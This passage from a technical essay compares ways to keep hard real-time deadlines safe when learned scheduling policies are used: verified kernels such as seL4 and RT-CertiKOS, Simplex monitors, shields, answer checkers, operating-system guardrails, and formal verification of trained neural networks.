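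The seL4 configuration that matters most for hard real-time tasks is the mixed-criticality one, which enforces processor budgets. Heiser describes a control loop that needs 20 ms of processor time in every 100 ms and shares a core with a network driver that must respond quickly or lose data. The driver has higher priority but may use only 2 microseconds in every 10. The loop therefore gets at least 80% of the core and finishes in about 25 ms, whatever the driver does.

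In June 2026, the verification company Proofcraft finished the functional-correctness proof of this configuration for 64-bit RISC-V processors. Work on the 64-bit Arm version continues. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* describes the RISC-V result as years in the making. The proof had to cover about 500 C functions, and the foundation's *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation* shows that one stage went ahead only because a member company paid for it.

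This proof shows that the kernel enforces budgets as specified, but not how long the kernel's own operations take. Researchers had calculated worst-case times for these operations in an earlier version, but the analysis lapsed when the chip designer Arm stopped publishing instruction timings and the kernel changed. *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis* (Sillitoe, Basit and colleagues, 2026) says that seL4 therefore "lost any hard real-time guarantees".

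After five to six months of work by a recent graduate, their new analysis can process the complete RISC-V kernel. It still uses placeholder instruction timings and assumes that every loop runs at most ten times, so its result of 21 million cycles for the slowest system call is only a rough estimate. The team expects sound instruction timings in early 2027. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* lists a further step after that, a method for proving that critical tasks meet their deadlines when untrusted tasks can interrupt them.

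Keeping a learned policy in a soft partition protects hard tasks only if the kernel isolates them in time as well as in memory. seL4 does not yet have a complete proof that it does both, which weakens the practical case for keeping learned policies out of safety functions.

### Proofs that reach deadlines

RT-CertiKOS, a real-time kernel from Yale, has proofs about the schedule itself. Liu and colleagues introduced the virtual timeline in 2020 to make these proofs manageable. A task's virtual timeline is the set of time slots that higher-priority tasks leave free.

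For example, three tasks might need, in order of priority, 1 slot in every 3, 2 in every 5 and 1 in every 9. Over the first nine slots, numbered 0 to 8, the first task runs in slots 0, 3 and 6. The second runs in slots 1 and 2 in its first period, and in slots 5 and 7 in its next. That leaves slots 4 and 8, and the third task runs in slot 4. A task's schedule doesn't depend on lower-priority tasks, so the proof can take the tasks one at a time, from highest priority to lowest.

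The team proved, down to the kernel's assembly code, that if a set of tasks passes the schedulability test, every task in it receives its full budget in every period. This took about 76,800 lines of new or changed code and proof, of which only about 2,000 concern the timelines. The proof covers only one x86 core and ignores the kernel's own running time and delays caused by shared caches. It also revealed that the old specification of the context switch left the contents of some registers undefined. This gap had not invalidated earlier proofs, in which tasks gave up the processor voluntarily, but it mattered once a timer could interrupt a task at any point.

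In 2019, researchers connected the same kernel to Prosa, the library of machine-checked scheduling proofs. They proved that no task in the kernel exceeds its budget and that the scheduler always runs the highest-priority task with work to do. Prosa's theorems then guarantee that a set of tasks that passes Prosa's test will miss no deadlines. The connection needed about half as much proof as the kernel's original schedulability argument of about 8,000 lines, and it left the running code unchanged. The result covers only strictly periodic tasks on one core and takes their worst-case execution times as given. Liu and colleagues note that it does not address isolation.

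In 2022, Liu and colleagues in the Yale group extended the verification to partitions that run in order of earliest deadline. They proved that each partition gets its full budget in every period as long as the budgets add up to no more than 100% of the core. The extension took 36,581 lines of proof and again assumed a single core without caches or kernel overhead. In tests on a small Intel computer, tasks finished at most 622 nanoseconds later than predicted, while their response times ranged from 2 to about 800 ms. The neglected overhead is evidently small on that machine, but the tests do not prove an upper limit on the delay.

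AI agents have also begun to write kernel proofs, which should reduce the work needed for results like these. But a kernel can be certified without a proof about its code. INTEGRITY-178B, a commercial kernel, is certified at the strictest level of the avionics software standard. It also has a machine-checked proof of isolation, but as Liu and colleagues point out, that proof covers only a model of the kernel and has no formal link to its code.

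### Failures of fixed policies

Conventional schedulers can fail even when they follow their rules correctly. In 1997, the Mars Pathfinder lander kept resetting itself because a low-priority weather task held a lock that a high-priority task needed, and medium-priority tasks kept the weather task from running and releasing it. Engineers reproduced the fault on a duplicate system on Earth. They fixed it by enabling priority inheritance, a standard option that temporarily raises the priority of the task holding a lock. Because the scheduler followed fixed rules, the cause was possible to find and the repair was easy to understand.

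Fixed rules can also starve soft tasks. Linux's former default scheduler served short jobs poorly, and always running the shortest job first can starve long ones. *ALPS*, a scheduler for short cloud-computing jobs, addresses both problems.

Supporters of exclusion can answer that ordinary adaptive algorithms handle such problems. ALPS simulates the shortest-first rule on recent jobs and sets priorities from the results, which cut average job duration by 57.2% compared with the old Linux default. It is a borderline example because its designers call this learning, but it relies on a textbook rule that engineers can inspect. In any case, exclusion permits a fully learned policy for soft tasks.

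### Spare capacity and changing workloads

Spare capacity requires a larger processor, which draws more power and needs more cooling. This matters more in a drone than in a factory press. Simple scheduling rules can increase the spare capacity needed. The quick test for fixed-priority scheduling guarantees deadlines only up to a load of 82.8% with two tasks and 78.0% with three, and the limit falls towards 69% as tasks are added. An exact response-time analysis often permits a higher load. Fixed partition timetables also waste processor time, because one partition's unused slots cannot easily go to another.

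However, a learned policy can do little to reduce the processor capacity that hard tasks need. Under the conditions of Liu and Layland's theorem, earliest-deadline-first scheduling already meets all deadlines up to full load, and no scheduler can guarantee them above that. A learned policy would also use processor time, 10% of the core in the three-task example. It could fit more soft work into the time that hard tasks leave unused, but it can do that from outside the safety function.

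With several cores, the theoretical case for simple rules is weaker, and a search program might place tasks better than an engineer would. But if the hard real-time tasks are known in advance, engineers can run the search before deployment and ship the resulting fixed assignment.

Changing workloads are a harder problem. Robots and vehicles now run neural networks for perception, and owners may install new applications, as with the robot that stumbled when an object detector competed with its navigation software. Conventional scheduling can solve part of this problem. *DERCA*, a design for an AI accelerator chip, lets an urgent task interrupt a neural network partway through a layer and uses an earliest-deadline-first scheduler on the chip. This adds less than 5% to worst-case execution time and allows formal schedulability analysis.

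Verified partitions can also help with new applications. Because the theorem about earliest-deadline-first partitions depends only on the total load, the kernel can decide whether to admit another partition by adding its load to the total and comparing the result with the limit. Liu and colleagues state the theorem for a fixed set of partitions, so engineers would still have to show that no partition misses a deadline while the set is changing.

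An admission test does not solve the problem of an application whose declared budget is too small for the situation it meets. A navigation program may need far more processor time in a crowded street than in an empty corridor. Engineers who exclude learned policies must either reserve enough time for the crowded street or make the robot slow down when its navigation software falls behind.

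## The case for confining an unproved policy with proved limits

A learned policy could give a navigation program extra processor time in a crowded street and give that time to other software in an empty corridor. Some engineers would allow this without proving anything about the model. They would instead prove an any-output theorem, which states that the code around the model keeps every task with a hard deadline on time, whatever the model returns. The model could then be as large and opaque as its designers liked.

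### Budgets and a policy outside the kernel

In the simplest design, the model has no control over hard tasks. It runs in an ordinary user process with a fixed time limit, reads queue lengths and waiting times from shared memory, and writes back a ranking of the soft tasks. When no hard task needs the core, the kernel reads the latest ranking and runs the highest-ranked task that is ready. If the process has crashed or used up its time, the kernel runs the soft tasks in turn.

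In the three-task example, the kernel would stop inference after 1 ms in every 10 and run A and B in their fixed order. A would still finish within 3 ms and B within 14 ms, because the ranking affects only the 6 ms in every 20 that the hard tasks leave free. The proof depends on isolation in time and memory, plus a check that a nonsensical ranking cannot corrupt the kernel.

The model could still starve a soft task by always ranking it last. Engineers can prevent this by having the model sort tasks into queues that conventional code serves. *No Provenance Left Behind* (Mao, Ujcich and Ma, 2027) describes Venus, a learned Linux scheduler that protects security logs. Under heavy load, logging software may not get enough processor time to save its records, and an attacker can exploit the missing records to avoid detection. Venus uses a small neural network to assign each task to one of four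 queues. Three of them have a waiting time that must pass before the queue can run again. The fourth, the primary queue, runs only when none of the others is eligible.

Mao and colleagues prove a limit on the gap between turns for the slowest of the restricted queues:

gap < s · N · (longest waiting time ÷ shortest waiting time)

where s is the time slice and N the number of queues. With four queues and waiting times of 2, 4 and 8 units, the limit is 16 slices, whatever the network decides. The limit applies to a queue, so a task with nine others ahead of it could wait ten times as long. It also leaves out the primary queue. The proof considers a single core with a time slice longer than every waiting time. In that case, two busy restricted queues could take turns forever while the primary queue got nothing.

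Venus then depends on sched_ext's stall watchdog, which by default acts after a ready task has waited 30 seconds. A policy's author can shorten this limit. In tests, Venus lost no log records in settings where other schedulers lost 39% to 98%, but Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee zero loss.

### A choice among verified schedules

A model can safely influence hard tasks if it only chooses among schedules that engineers have already checked. Both of these timetables meet every deadline in the three-task system:

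| Time (ms) | Soft tasks late | Soft tasks early |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Inference | Inference |
| 1–3 | A | A |
| 3–9 | B | Soft tasks |
| 9–10 | B | B |
| 10–11 | Inference | Inference |
| 11–13 | A | A |
| 13–14 | B | B |
| 14–20 | Soft tasks | B |

The model could pick the second timetable when it predicts a burst of short requests, so that soft work starts at 3 ms instead of 14 ms. Each timetable begins and ends with no hard tasks pending, so the model can choose either one at the start of each 20 ms cycle and the hard tasks will still meet their deadlines.

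Switching timetables in the middle of a cycle can cause a missed deadline even if engineers have verified both timetables. Suppose the kernel follows the "early" timetable until 9 ms and then changes to the "late" one. B runs from 9 to 10 ms and from 13 to 14 ms, so it gets 2 ms instead of 8 and misses its deadline. The proof therefore has to cover when the model may switch as well as the schedules themselves. This makes the design safe but slow to react, and it offers only the schedules engineers thought of in advance.

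### The Simplex architecture

Simplex gives the model more freedom. It pairs a fast, unverified controller with a simple, verified one. A monitor hands control to the simple controller when the system gets close to a state that the simple controller could not recover from. Lui Sha pioneered the design for control systems, and engineers now call the general approach runtime assurance.

For a scheduler, the switching rule can use slack, the time that hard tasks can still wait without missing their deadlines. In the example, suppose A has run once and B has not started. At time t, before 10 ms, B needs 8 ms, and inference and A will need 3 ms more before B's deadline at 20 ms. The slack is 20 − t − 8 − 3, or 9 − t. Suppose the monitor checks every millisecond and a switch takes 0.2 ms. The monitor must switch whenever the slack is below 1.2 ms, because the next check might be too late. Soft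 tasks can then run from t = 3 ms until 8 ms instead of 9 ms. They regain most of that lost millisecond after B finishes.

A cautious monitor can reduce performance much more than this. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in simulated cars and tried to reduce it. In the earlier design they build on, a neural network drives while a monitor made of conventional code looks for obstacles in laser range data. The monitor is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. Engineers can use this to calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. If the network misses an obstacle, the monitor stops the car. The monitor has no information about lanes, so it may also brake for an obstacle in the next lane.

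Synergistic Simplex adds two-way communication between the network and the monitor. When the network proposes an unsafe action, the monitor sends back the limits that the action broke and lets the network try again. The monitor overrides the network only if the second action also fails the check. Bansal and colleagues prove that the final action is always safe, given three assumptions: the check never approves an unsafe action, the monitor always has a safe action that keeps the system within a known set of safe states, and the system starts in that set and stays within the conditions for which engineers verified the monitor.

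The monitor can also use some of the network's outputs, although designers of such systems normally forbid this. Each output it uses must be independent of the function it guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other, directly or through other functions. A monitor that guards obstacle detection can use lane detection, for example, because obstacle detection does not depend on it. The monitor must not use an earlier processing stage that feeds obstacle detection, because a fault there could mislead both the network and the monitor. The proof does not cover outputs that depend on obstacle detection, since using them would create a loop.

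Using lane detection adds some risk if both functions fail at once. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to the next component, the formulas of Bansal and colleagues give a 75% chance of unsafe behaviour with no monitor, 50% with the original monitor and 62.5% with the new one. They exclude this double failure from the guarantees of both designs. However, their definition of independence requires only that no path connect the two functions. Two outputs of the same network could meet this definition and still share earlier layers, so a single fault could make both functions fail.

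In the simulations, the network failed to see a parked obstacle. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the unmonitored car crashed in all ten runs, while both monitors prevented every crash by stopping the car. When the obstacle was in the next lane, nothing crashed, but the car finished its route in only one of ten runs with the original monitor and in seven with the monitor that had lane information. In a separate experiment, a planner that could use the monitor's limits finished 29 of 39 runs. All these tests assume stationary obstacles and working sensors, and the lane tests also assume correct lane detection.

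The independence condition also applies to schedulers. If a model predicts how long B will run and orders the tasks accordingly, the monitor must calculate slack from B's verified worst-case time, not from that prediction. A second attempt at inference also uses processor time. If inference may run twice in every 10 ms period, B still finishes on time, at 16 ms, but the soft tasks get only 4 ms in every 20 ms instead of 6 ms.

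### Shields

A shield removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, so the policy never needs correcting. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues built two kinds for mixtures of hard and soft tasks. The first solves the game between scheduler and environment in advance and permits every safe action. This gives the learner the most freedom, but the number of states grows exponentially with the description of the tasks. The second needs no advance calculation. Whenever hard tasks are ready, it runs the one with the earliest deadline, and it leaves the learner only the remaining time. It scales to larger systems, but it forbids any timetable that runs a soft task before a hard task that is ready.

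In one published example, a hard task and a soft task both arrive every 3 clock ticks and must finish within 2. The hard task needs 1 tick. The soft task needs 1 tick with probability 40% and 2 ticks with probability 60%, and each missed soft deadline carries a penalty of 10. If the soft task runs first and has not finished after 1 tick, the shield stops it from continuing, because the hard task needs the next tick. The soft task therefore misses its deadline 60% of the time, for an average penalty of 2 per tick. Never running the soft task would raise that average to 3.3. Running the hard task first also gives an average of 2, so the shield that takes less computation does no worse here.

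For larger systems, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues combined shields with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each action by simulating possible futures. The combination worked on systems with more than 10²⁰ states and outperformed shielded deep Q-learning.

A shield can also hinder learning. The learner finds out how long a soft job takes only if the job runs to completion, and the hard tasks may not leave enough time for that. Suppose a hard task arrives every 4 ticks and must run for 2 ticks immediately, while a soft task arrives every 3 ticks and needs 1 or 2 ticks of running time within 2 ticks of arriving. Four soft jobs arrive in every 12 ticks, but only one has 2 free ticks before its deadline. Learning is still possible here, but if the hard tasks were slightly busier, the learner might never observe a long soft job finishing.

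Saxena and colleagues object that a shield needs a model of the system, which is difficult to build for an operating system and only approximates the real one. Engineers would therefore need run-time monitoring anyway. The objection is good for properties that depend on many parts of the kernel, such as the time needed to load a page of memory. It is weaker for hard deadlines, because a scheduling shield needs only arrival times, deadlines and worst-case execution times, which engineers need for any schedulability proof.

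### Checking each answer

Some problems are hard to solve but have answers that are easy to check. For such problems, an untrusted network can propose an answer, along with a witness that lets a simple program confirm it. *Learning-assisted schedulability analysis* (Baruah, Ekberg and Sudvarg, 2025) applies this approach to deciding whether a set of tasks will meet its deadlines under fixed priorities, which a system that accepts new tasks while running has to do quickly.

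A neural network predicts a response time for each task, and a checker puts each prediction into the right-hand side of the response-time formula. The checker accepts the task set only if no result is larger than the prediction it came from and every prediction is within the task's deadline. Any prediction that passes is a true upper bound on the response time, so a bad prediction cannot make the checker accept an unsafe task set.

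For task B in the three-task example, the right-hand side is 14 ms for any prediction above 10 ms and up to 20 ms. The checker therefore accepts predictions from 14 to 20 ms but rejects one of 12 ms, even though B would be on time. Because the checker always rejects a prediction that is too low, Baruah and colleagues penalised such errors 100 times as heavily in training as predictions that were too high.

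Without a checker, a network that output only yes or no wrongly approved 1.8% of the four-task systems in tests. With the checker, there were no wrong approvals, and the method approved 74% of schedulable four-task systems and more than half of schedulable 20-task systems. On four-task systems generated differently from the training data, overall accuracy dropped from 83% to 66%, but all the errors were rejections of schedulable systems.

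The speed advantage is less clear. On a Raspberry Pi 4, the network and checker took at most 629 microseconds, while an exact analysis once took about 25 milliseconds. But that was over 1,000 times the exact method's average, so the average must be below about 25 microseconds, compared with a few hundred for the network. An engineer could also stop the exact analysis after a millisecond and reject any set it had not yet decided, which would be just as safe and might accept more systems. Baruah and colleagues chose this problem mainly because it is familiar, and they suggest harder ones, such as dividing tasks among several processors.

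The method needs a witness that a program can check quickly. Problems with such witnesses form the complexity class NP, which includes the fixed-priority question. The same question for earliest-deadline-first scheduling is almost certainly outside NP when deadlines can be shorter than periods, because confirming a "yes" can require checking an enormous number of points in time.

Whole schedules can serve as proposals too. Blanco, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems*, schedule hard and soft neural-network jobs on a platform with several different accelerators. Before the system starts, a conventional program computes a reference schedule that meets every hard deadline. During operation, a reinforcement-learned scheduler proposes what each accelerator should do next. The proposal must end between pieces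 of hard work, and a checker accepts it only if:

- each piece of hard work runs on a suitable accelerator, one at a time, after the pieces it depends on;
- every hard job that ends within the proposal meets its deadline;
- the proposal completes all the hard work that the reference schedule would have completed by then; and
- no piece finishes so late that it would delay a later piece in the reference schedule.

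If all four conditions hold, the system can return to the reference schedule when the proposal ends. All unfinished hard work still has its reserved slot, and the system skips slots for work it has already done. The same argument applies after every proposal, so the hard deadlines hold indefinitely whatever the learned scheduler does. If a proposal fails the check, the system follows the reference schedule and discards the proposal's soft work. Blanco and colleagues' timing analysis includes an upper limit on the time spent generating, checking and dispatching each proposal.

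This check can reject safe proposals, because an exact check would take too long. Adding up the remaining work is not enough, since three jobs of 6 ms need 18 ms but do not fit on two processors that each have 10 ms free. The choice of reference schedule also strongly affects which proposals pass. In the three-task example, treat B as eight pieces of 1 ms each. If the reference is the timetable with soft tasks late, the checker rejects the "early" timetable at 10 ms, because the reference has completed seven pieces of B by then and the proposal only one. If the reference is the "early" timetable, both pass. Engineers should therefore choose a reference that runs hard tasks as late as it safely can, and Blanco and colleagues offer an option to shift theirs later.

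### Guardrails for operating systems

The guardrails of Saxena and colleagues cover much more than scheduling. They let kernel developers write down a property and what should happen if a learned policy violates it. There are six types of property:

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Inputs resemble the training data | A long run of unfamiliar inputs may mean that the model needs retraining |
| Similar inputs lead to similar decisions | Noisy measurements should not cause large changes in network traffic control |
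| Outputs stay within legal bounds | A memory allocation must fit in the available memory |
| Decisions are good enough | A cache policy must do better than replacing items at random |
| Inference costs less than it gains | The delay from running the model must be smaller than the time it saves |
| The system stays fair and responsive | Scheduling delays must stay within limits |

A guardrail can respond to a violation in four ways. It can report the violation for later analysis, replace the learned policy with a safe fallback, request retraining of the model, or lower the priority of tasks or even kill them. Retraining happens offline, and the system must stop malicious programs from triggering it repeatedly.

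Each guardrail consists of triggers, rules and actions. A trigger is either a timer, with a start, interval and end, or a call to a particular kernel function. A rule is a condition, such as a latency of at most 20 ms. Guardrails share a store of measurements, so a rule can combine data from different parts of the kernel. The design calls for a compiler to turn each guardrail into an eBPF program or kernel module.

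Saxena and colleagues demonstrate the idea on LinnOS, a neural network that predicts whether a request to a solid-state drive will be slow. If it wrongly predicts a fast response, the kernel sends the request to a slow drive, an error called a false submit. A guardrail checks the false-submit rate every second and turns the model off if the rate exceeds 5%. In their test, average latency after the guardrail acted was lower than with LinnOS running without it.

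This works for storage because a slow request does little harm. Task A in the three-task example runs 100 times a second, so a similar rule for its deadlines would allow five misses every second. Such guardrails can protect the quality of soft tasks, but hard tasks need a limit that acts before the deadline.

### Whether a fallback suffices

A fallback verified from an idle start can still fail if it takes over mid-cycle. In the three-task example with soft tasks running first, it must take over by 9 ms if the model stays on. Turning the model off extends this to 10 ms, because the fallback does not need the next millisecond of inference. At 10 ms, A needs 2 ms and B needs 8 ms, which uses all of the remaining 10 ms. Engineers can use the extra millisecond to cover the time needed to detect a problem and switch.

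Blanco and colleagues' checker solves the problem more generally by accepting a proposal only if the fallback would still work afterwards. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) describes a shield that enforces limits on how old a system's data may become, but its guarantee holds only while a safe next step exists. In a scheduler, a job that exceeds its assumed worst-case execution time could remove every safe step. Blanco and colleagues get those times from profiling, which may miss the true worst case.

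Defenders of confinement reply that such an overrun would break a conventional schedule too. This is only partly true, because a learned policy may already have used the slack that would have absorbed it. If B needs 9 ms instead of 8, it finishes at 15 ms in the timetable that places soft tasks late, but misses its deadline in the other timetable. The safety case should therefore require some slack that the model cannot use, although this reduces performance.

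The fallback can also contain errors. *A Case Study on Model Checking and Runtime Verification for Awkernel* (Hasegawa, Kambe and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the conventional scheduler of an operating system for self-driving vehicles. A task sets a timer and then goes to sleep. If the timer goes off just before the task falls asleep, the scheduler ignores the wake-up because the task is still running, and the task then sleeps forever. Switching from a learned policy to this scheduler would not have been safe. Hasegawa and colleagues used model checking to help find rare sequences like this one, because run-time monitoring can examine only the sequences that occur.

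Detection also has to come in time. At the sched_ext watchdog's default setting, a task like A could miss about 3,000 deadlines before the watchdog acted. Much faster monitors exist. Bristot de Oliveira's *Efficient runtime verification for the Linux kernel* describes a tool that turns a diagram of permitted event sequences into a table in C. The kernel checks each event with a single table lookup, however large the diagram is. A model of Linux task behaviour with 9,017 states took less than 800 kilobytes, and in tests the checks added less overhead than just recording the same events.

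These monitors check the order of events, though, so they can miss a task that does everything in the right order but late. Their responses are also limited. According to *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026), Linux's own subsystem for such monitors responds to a violation by printing a message or stopping the kernel. Stopping the kernel may be acceptable in a factory press that brakes when its computer fails, but not in an aircraft in flight. Shields and checkers largely avoid this problem because they act before an unsafe decision takes effect.

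Monitors can also conflict with each other. Fixing one violation may cause another, so that the system oscillates between them, which Saxena and colleagues name as an open problem. For example, one guardrail might turn the model off because inference takes too long, and another might turn it back on because soft tasks then wait too long. Engineers could require a minimum time between switches, or keep the model off until someone restarts it. The second option prevents oscillation, but a single false alarm then removes the benefit of the model until the restart.

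For hard tasks, it is enough to limit the number of switches and include them in the analysis. If the three-task system can switch at most once every 10 ms and each switch takes 0.2 ms, B finishes by 14.4 ms. The hard tasks are safe even if the system keeps switching back and forth, although the soft tasks may run worse than they would have without a model.

### What remains of the benefit

Tight limits can remove most of the benefit of a learned policy, as with the car that finished one route in ten. The same experiments suggest that giving the monitor better information can recover much of that loss. Blanco and colleagues report that their confined scheduler met all hard deadlines, met more soft deadlines than earlier schedulers, and used the accelerators better.

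In the three-task example, the benefit is small because the model can only decide when to use the 6 ms of processor time that the hard tasks leave and which soft task gets it. A short hand-written rule could run soft tasks early whenever there is enough slack. To justify its 1 ms of inference in every 10, the model would have to predict bursts or choose among soft tasks much better than such a rule. A larger model would have to do better still, since each extra millisecond per inference takes 2 ms from the soft tasks in every 20 ms cycle.

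Confinement is most restrictive when safe decisions are hard to recognise, because the checker must reject any good schedule that it cannot confirm is safe in time. To use those schedules, engineers need either a better checker or a proof about the model itself.

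## The case for proving properties of the trained model

Code around a learned policy can keep bad decisions from delaying tasks with hard deadlines, but it does not prevent the policy from making them. For example, a policy might throttle a nearly empty queue. The system may still meet every hard deadline while doing less work than it could, so a theorem that holds for any model output does not rule out this mistake. Researchers who verify neural networks want to prove that the trained model never makes it, whatever input the model receives.

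### Properties that depend on the model

Such a proof needs a condition P on the inputs and a condition Q on the outputs:

for every input v that satisfies P, the output π_θ(v) satisfies Q

For the queue, P could be that it is less than a tenth full, and Q that the model does not lower the sending rate. A program called a verifier searches for an input that satisfies P but makes the model violate Q. If it finds one, engineers can replay it as a test. Otherwise, it either proves that none exists or runs out of time.

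A filter could also enforce this rule by checking the queue length and overriding the model, which would take only a few instructions. But a proof uses no processor time at runtime, and a failed proof can reveal before deployment that the model has learned the wrong thing.

Proof has a bigger advantage over filtering when a property compares decisions on different inputs. *vPALs* (2024) describes a resource manager that uses a small neural network for each application to relate the application's latency to how much its tasks wait for the processor and the disk. The property to verify is monotonicity, meaning that less waiting must go with lower latency. A filter receives one input at a time, so it would have to run the model on many other inputs to check this. Robustness is similarly hard to check because a filter would need the model's output for every nearby measurement to confirm that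 a small measurement error would not change a decision much.

### How a verifier works

Many networks consist of weighted sums followed by the function max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is active when its u is positive. Take a network with two inputs, x and z, both between 0 and 1:

h₁ = max(0, x − z)
h₂ = max(0, x + z − 1)
output = 0.5·h₁ + 0.25·h₂

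The inputs might be the lengths of two queues, and the output might be the share of a core that the first queue gets. The property is that the output never exceeds 0.65.

An exact verifier considers which neurons are active. Once it fixes that pattern, the network reduces to a linear function whose maximum is easy to find.

| Active neurons | Where this happens | Output | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
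| h₁ and h₂ | x ≥ z and x + z ≥ 1 | 0.75x − 0.25z − 0.25 | 0.5 |
| h₁ only | x ≥ z and x + z ≤ 1 | 0.5x − 0.5z | 0.5 |
| h₂ only | x ≤ z and x + z ≥ 1 | 0.25x + 0.25z − 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither | x ≤ z and x + z ≤ 1 | 0 | 0 |

The true maximum is 0.5, at x = 1 and z = 0, so the property holds. But n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 280 trillion for just 48 neurons, so exact verifiers depend on ruling out large groups of patterns at once.

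Interval bounds, a form of abstract interpretation, need much less computation. Both x − z and x + z − 1 lie between −1 and 1, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. This bound is correct but does not settle whether the output can exceed 0.65. It is too high because it ignores that h₁ and h₂ cannot both equal 1 for the same input: h₁ = 1 requires z = 0, and h₂ = 1 requires z = 1.

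Splitting the input range at z = 0.5 solves the problem. If z is at most 0.5, then h₁ is at most 1 and h₂ is at most 0.5, so the output is at most 0.625. If z is at least 0.5, then h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is at most 1, so the output is at most 0.5. These two cases cover every input, so the output is always below 0.65.

Another option is to track how each neuron depends on the inputs. When u lies between −1 and 1, max(0, u) is at most (u + 1)/2. Therefore h₁ is at most (x − z + 1)/2, h₂ is at most (x + z)/2, and the output is at most 0.375x − 0.125z + 0.25. The largest value of that formula is 0.625, so linear bounds prove the property without splitting.

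Leading verifiers combine these methods. They compute linear bounds on a graphics processor and, where the bounds are too loose, split an input range or consider a neuron's active and inactive cases separately.

### Proofs over several decisions

A scheduler makes decisions repeatedly, and each one affects what it observes next. In 2021, a group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem built a tool called whiRL to verify learned policies over several decisions. Its first version could find violations within a few steps but rarely prove that longer runs had none. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) presented a second version that could prove this.

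The tool joins k copies of the network, one for each decision, and adds constraints on how the inputs can change between them. One of the networks tested was Aurora, which controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is the last ten network readings, each with three numbers. Consecutive inputs share nine readings, so five decisions involve only 14 different readings, or 42 numbers instead of 150. Without this constraint, the verifier would spend time checking impossible sequences.

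To prove that a policy will eventually make a desired decision, the tool looks for k consecutive decisions, starting from any state, that don't include it. If no such sequence exists, the policy must make that decision at least once in every k, however long the system runs. For Aurora, Amir and colleagues proved that when network conditions stay excellent, at least one of every two consecutive decisions raises the sending rate. That proof took a few seconds on a six-core desktop computer. They also proved that when heavy losses persist, at least one of every five consecutive decisions lowers the rate, which took about four and a half hours.

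DeepRM, the job scheduler they studied, is closer to an operating system component. It assigns a cluster's processors and memory to queued jobs. In the version they tested, the network scores six actions: starting any one of five jobs, or waiting. It should wait when no resources are free, but the first version of whiRL had found cases where it did not.

The second version proved within seconds the more general result that, whenever the five jobs are identical, the network scores starting job 2 above waiting, whatever resources are free. The failures were therefore normal behaviour for such queues, and the network's correct choice to start a job when the cluster was empty did not depend on the cluster being empty. A filter could have blocked the impossible starts, but engineers might then never have learned that the load was not affecting the model's choice.

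Amir and colleagues also trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until they earned similar rewards. The copies differed in when they failed to slow down. Some failed only when past readings varied by at least a factor of two, while for others the absolute size of the readings mattered. An average test score would not have revealed this difference.

### Training with certificates

If a verifier finds that a model breaks a property, engineers can retrain it and hope for a better result. The LDOS team instead uses verification during training. In its SIGOPS article, the team gives Canopy (EuroSys 2026) and Galileo (NSDI 2026) as examples.

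Canopy improves Orca, a learned controller that adjusts the congestion window, which limits how much data a sender may have in transit. A conventional algorithm in Linux proposes a window and Orca's neural network changes it. Canopy's designers wanted three properties:

- if recent queueing delays have all been long, the window must not grow;
- if they have all been short, the window must not shrink; and
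- an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The second property is the rule about nearly empty queues, since a short delay means that little data is waiting.

Orca did badly on all three properties. Adding random errors of up to 5% to its delay measurements reduced its link utilization by as much as 18%. As training continued, its ordinary reward rose, but its score for satisfying the first two properties fell.

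A yes-or-no verdict would give the training process little to work with, because a model that almost satisfies a property would score no better than one that is far from it. Canopy therefore measures how close the model is. It divides the range of possible delays into five pieces and uses interval bounds to calculate how much the window could change for each piece. The score is the fraction of that calculated range that satisfies the property. Suppose the window could change by anything from −2 to +6 packets, and the property forbids shrinking. Six of the eight units are acceptable, so the score is 0.75. With R as the ordinary reward and V as this score, training maximises

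(1 − λ)·R + λ·V

with λ = 0.25 in the version that worked best.

The designers first released Canopy under the name C3. They tested that version on 22 recorded or artificial patterns of network capacity. At every decision they divided the delay range into 50 pieces and counted how many the verifier could prove:

| Property | Orca | C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Window must not grow after long delays | 24–44% | 54–69% |
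| Window must not shrink after short delays | 14–43% | 67–75% |

C3 was also more reliable in use. The same measurement errors reduced its use of the link by at most 2%. Its 95th-percentile delays were 7% to 38% shorter than Orca's on links with small buffers and 29% to 78% shorter with large ones. However, it used 7.5% less of the available capacity on highly variable links with large buffers, and its training was almost five times slower.

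These are large improvements, but C3 still lacked a proof for a quarter to almost half of the pieces. Some failures may come from loose interval bounds and others from real violations, and the percentages do not separate the two. The proofs also fix every input except delay at its measured value, so they cover only a narrow slice of the possible inputs around each situation that arose in the tests. This makes them much weaker than a theorem about every possible situation.

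### Certificates from a model of the system

Galileo uses a different kind of certificate, an upper bound on latency that should hold even if conditions change slightly. *Towards Performance Robustness for Microservices* (Saxena, Vipat and colleagues, 2026) applies Galileo to two learned controllers for applications made of many small services. One decides how much processor time each service gets, and the other limits how many requests enter.

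The bounds come from a model in queueing theory, in which requests arrive at a service at rate λ and the service can process them at rate μ. The time a request spends in the service is exponentially distributed with rate μ − λ, so 99% of requests finish within 4.6/(μ − λ) seconds. If a service can handle 100 requests a second and receives 80, this limit is 230 milliseconds. If processing slows by 5% and arrivals rise by 5%, it is 419 milliseconds. If both change by 10%, it is 2.3 seconds. A controller that uses only recent latency cannot detect how close the service is to this sharp rise.

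Real applications pass requests through several services, and measuring every rate would take a lot of resources. Galileo instead fits a distribution to the total latency, makes ten small changes to the controller's settings and observes the effects. It uses these to estimate the latency after the worst permitted change in conditions. During training, the controller receives a lower reward when this estimate is above the target. In use, a shield replaces any action that would push the estimate too high.

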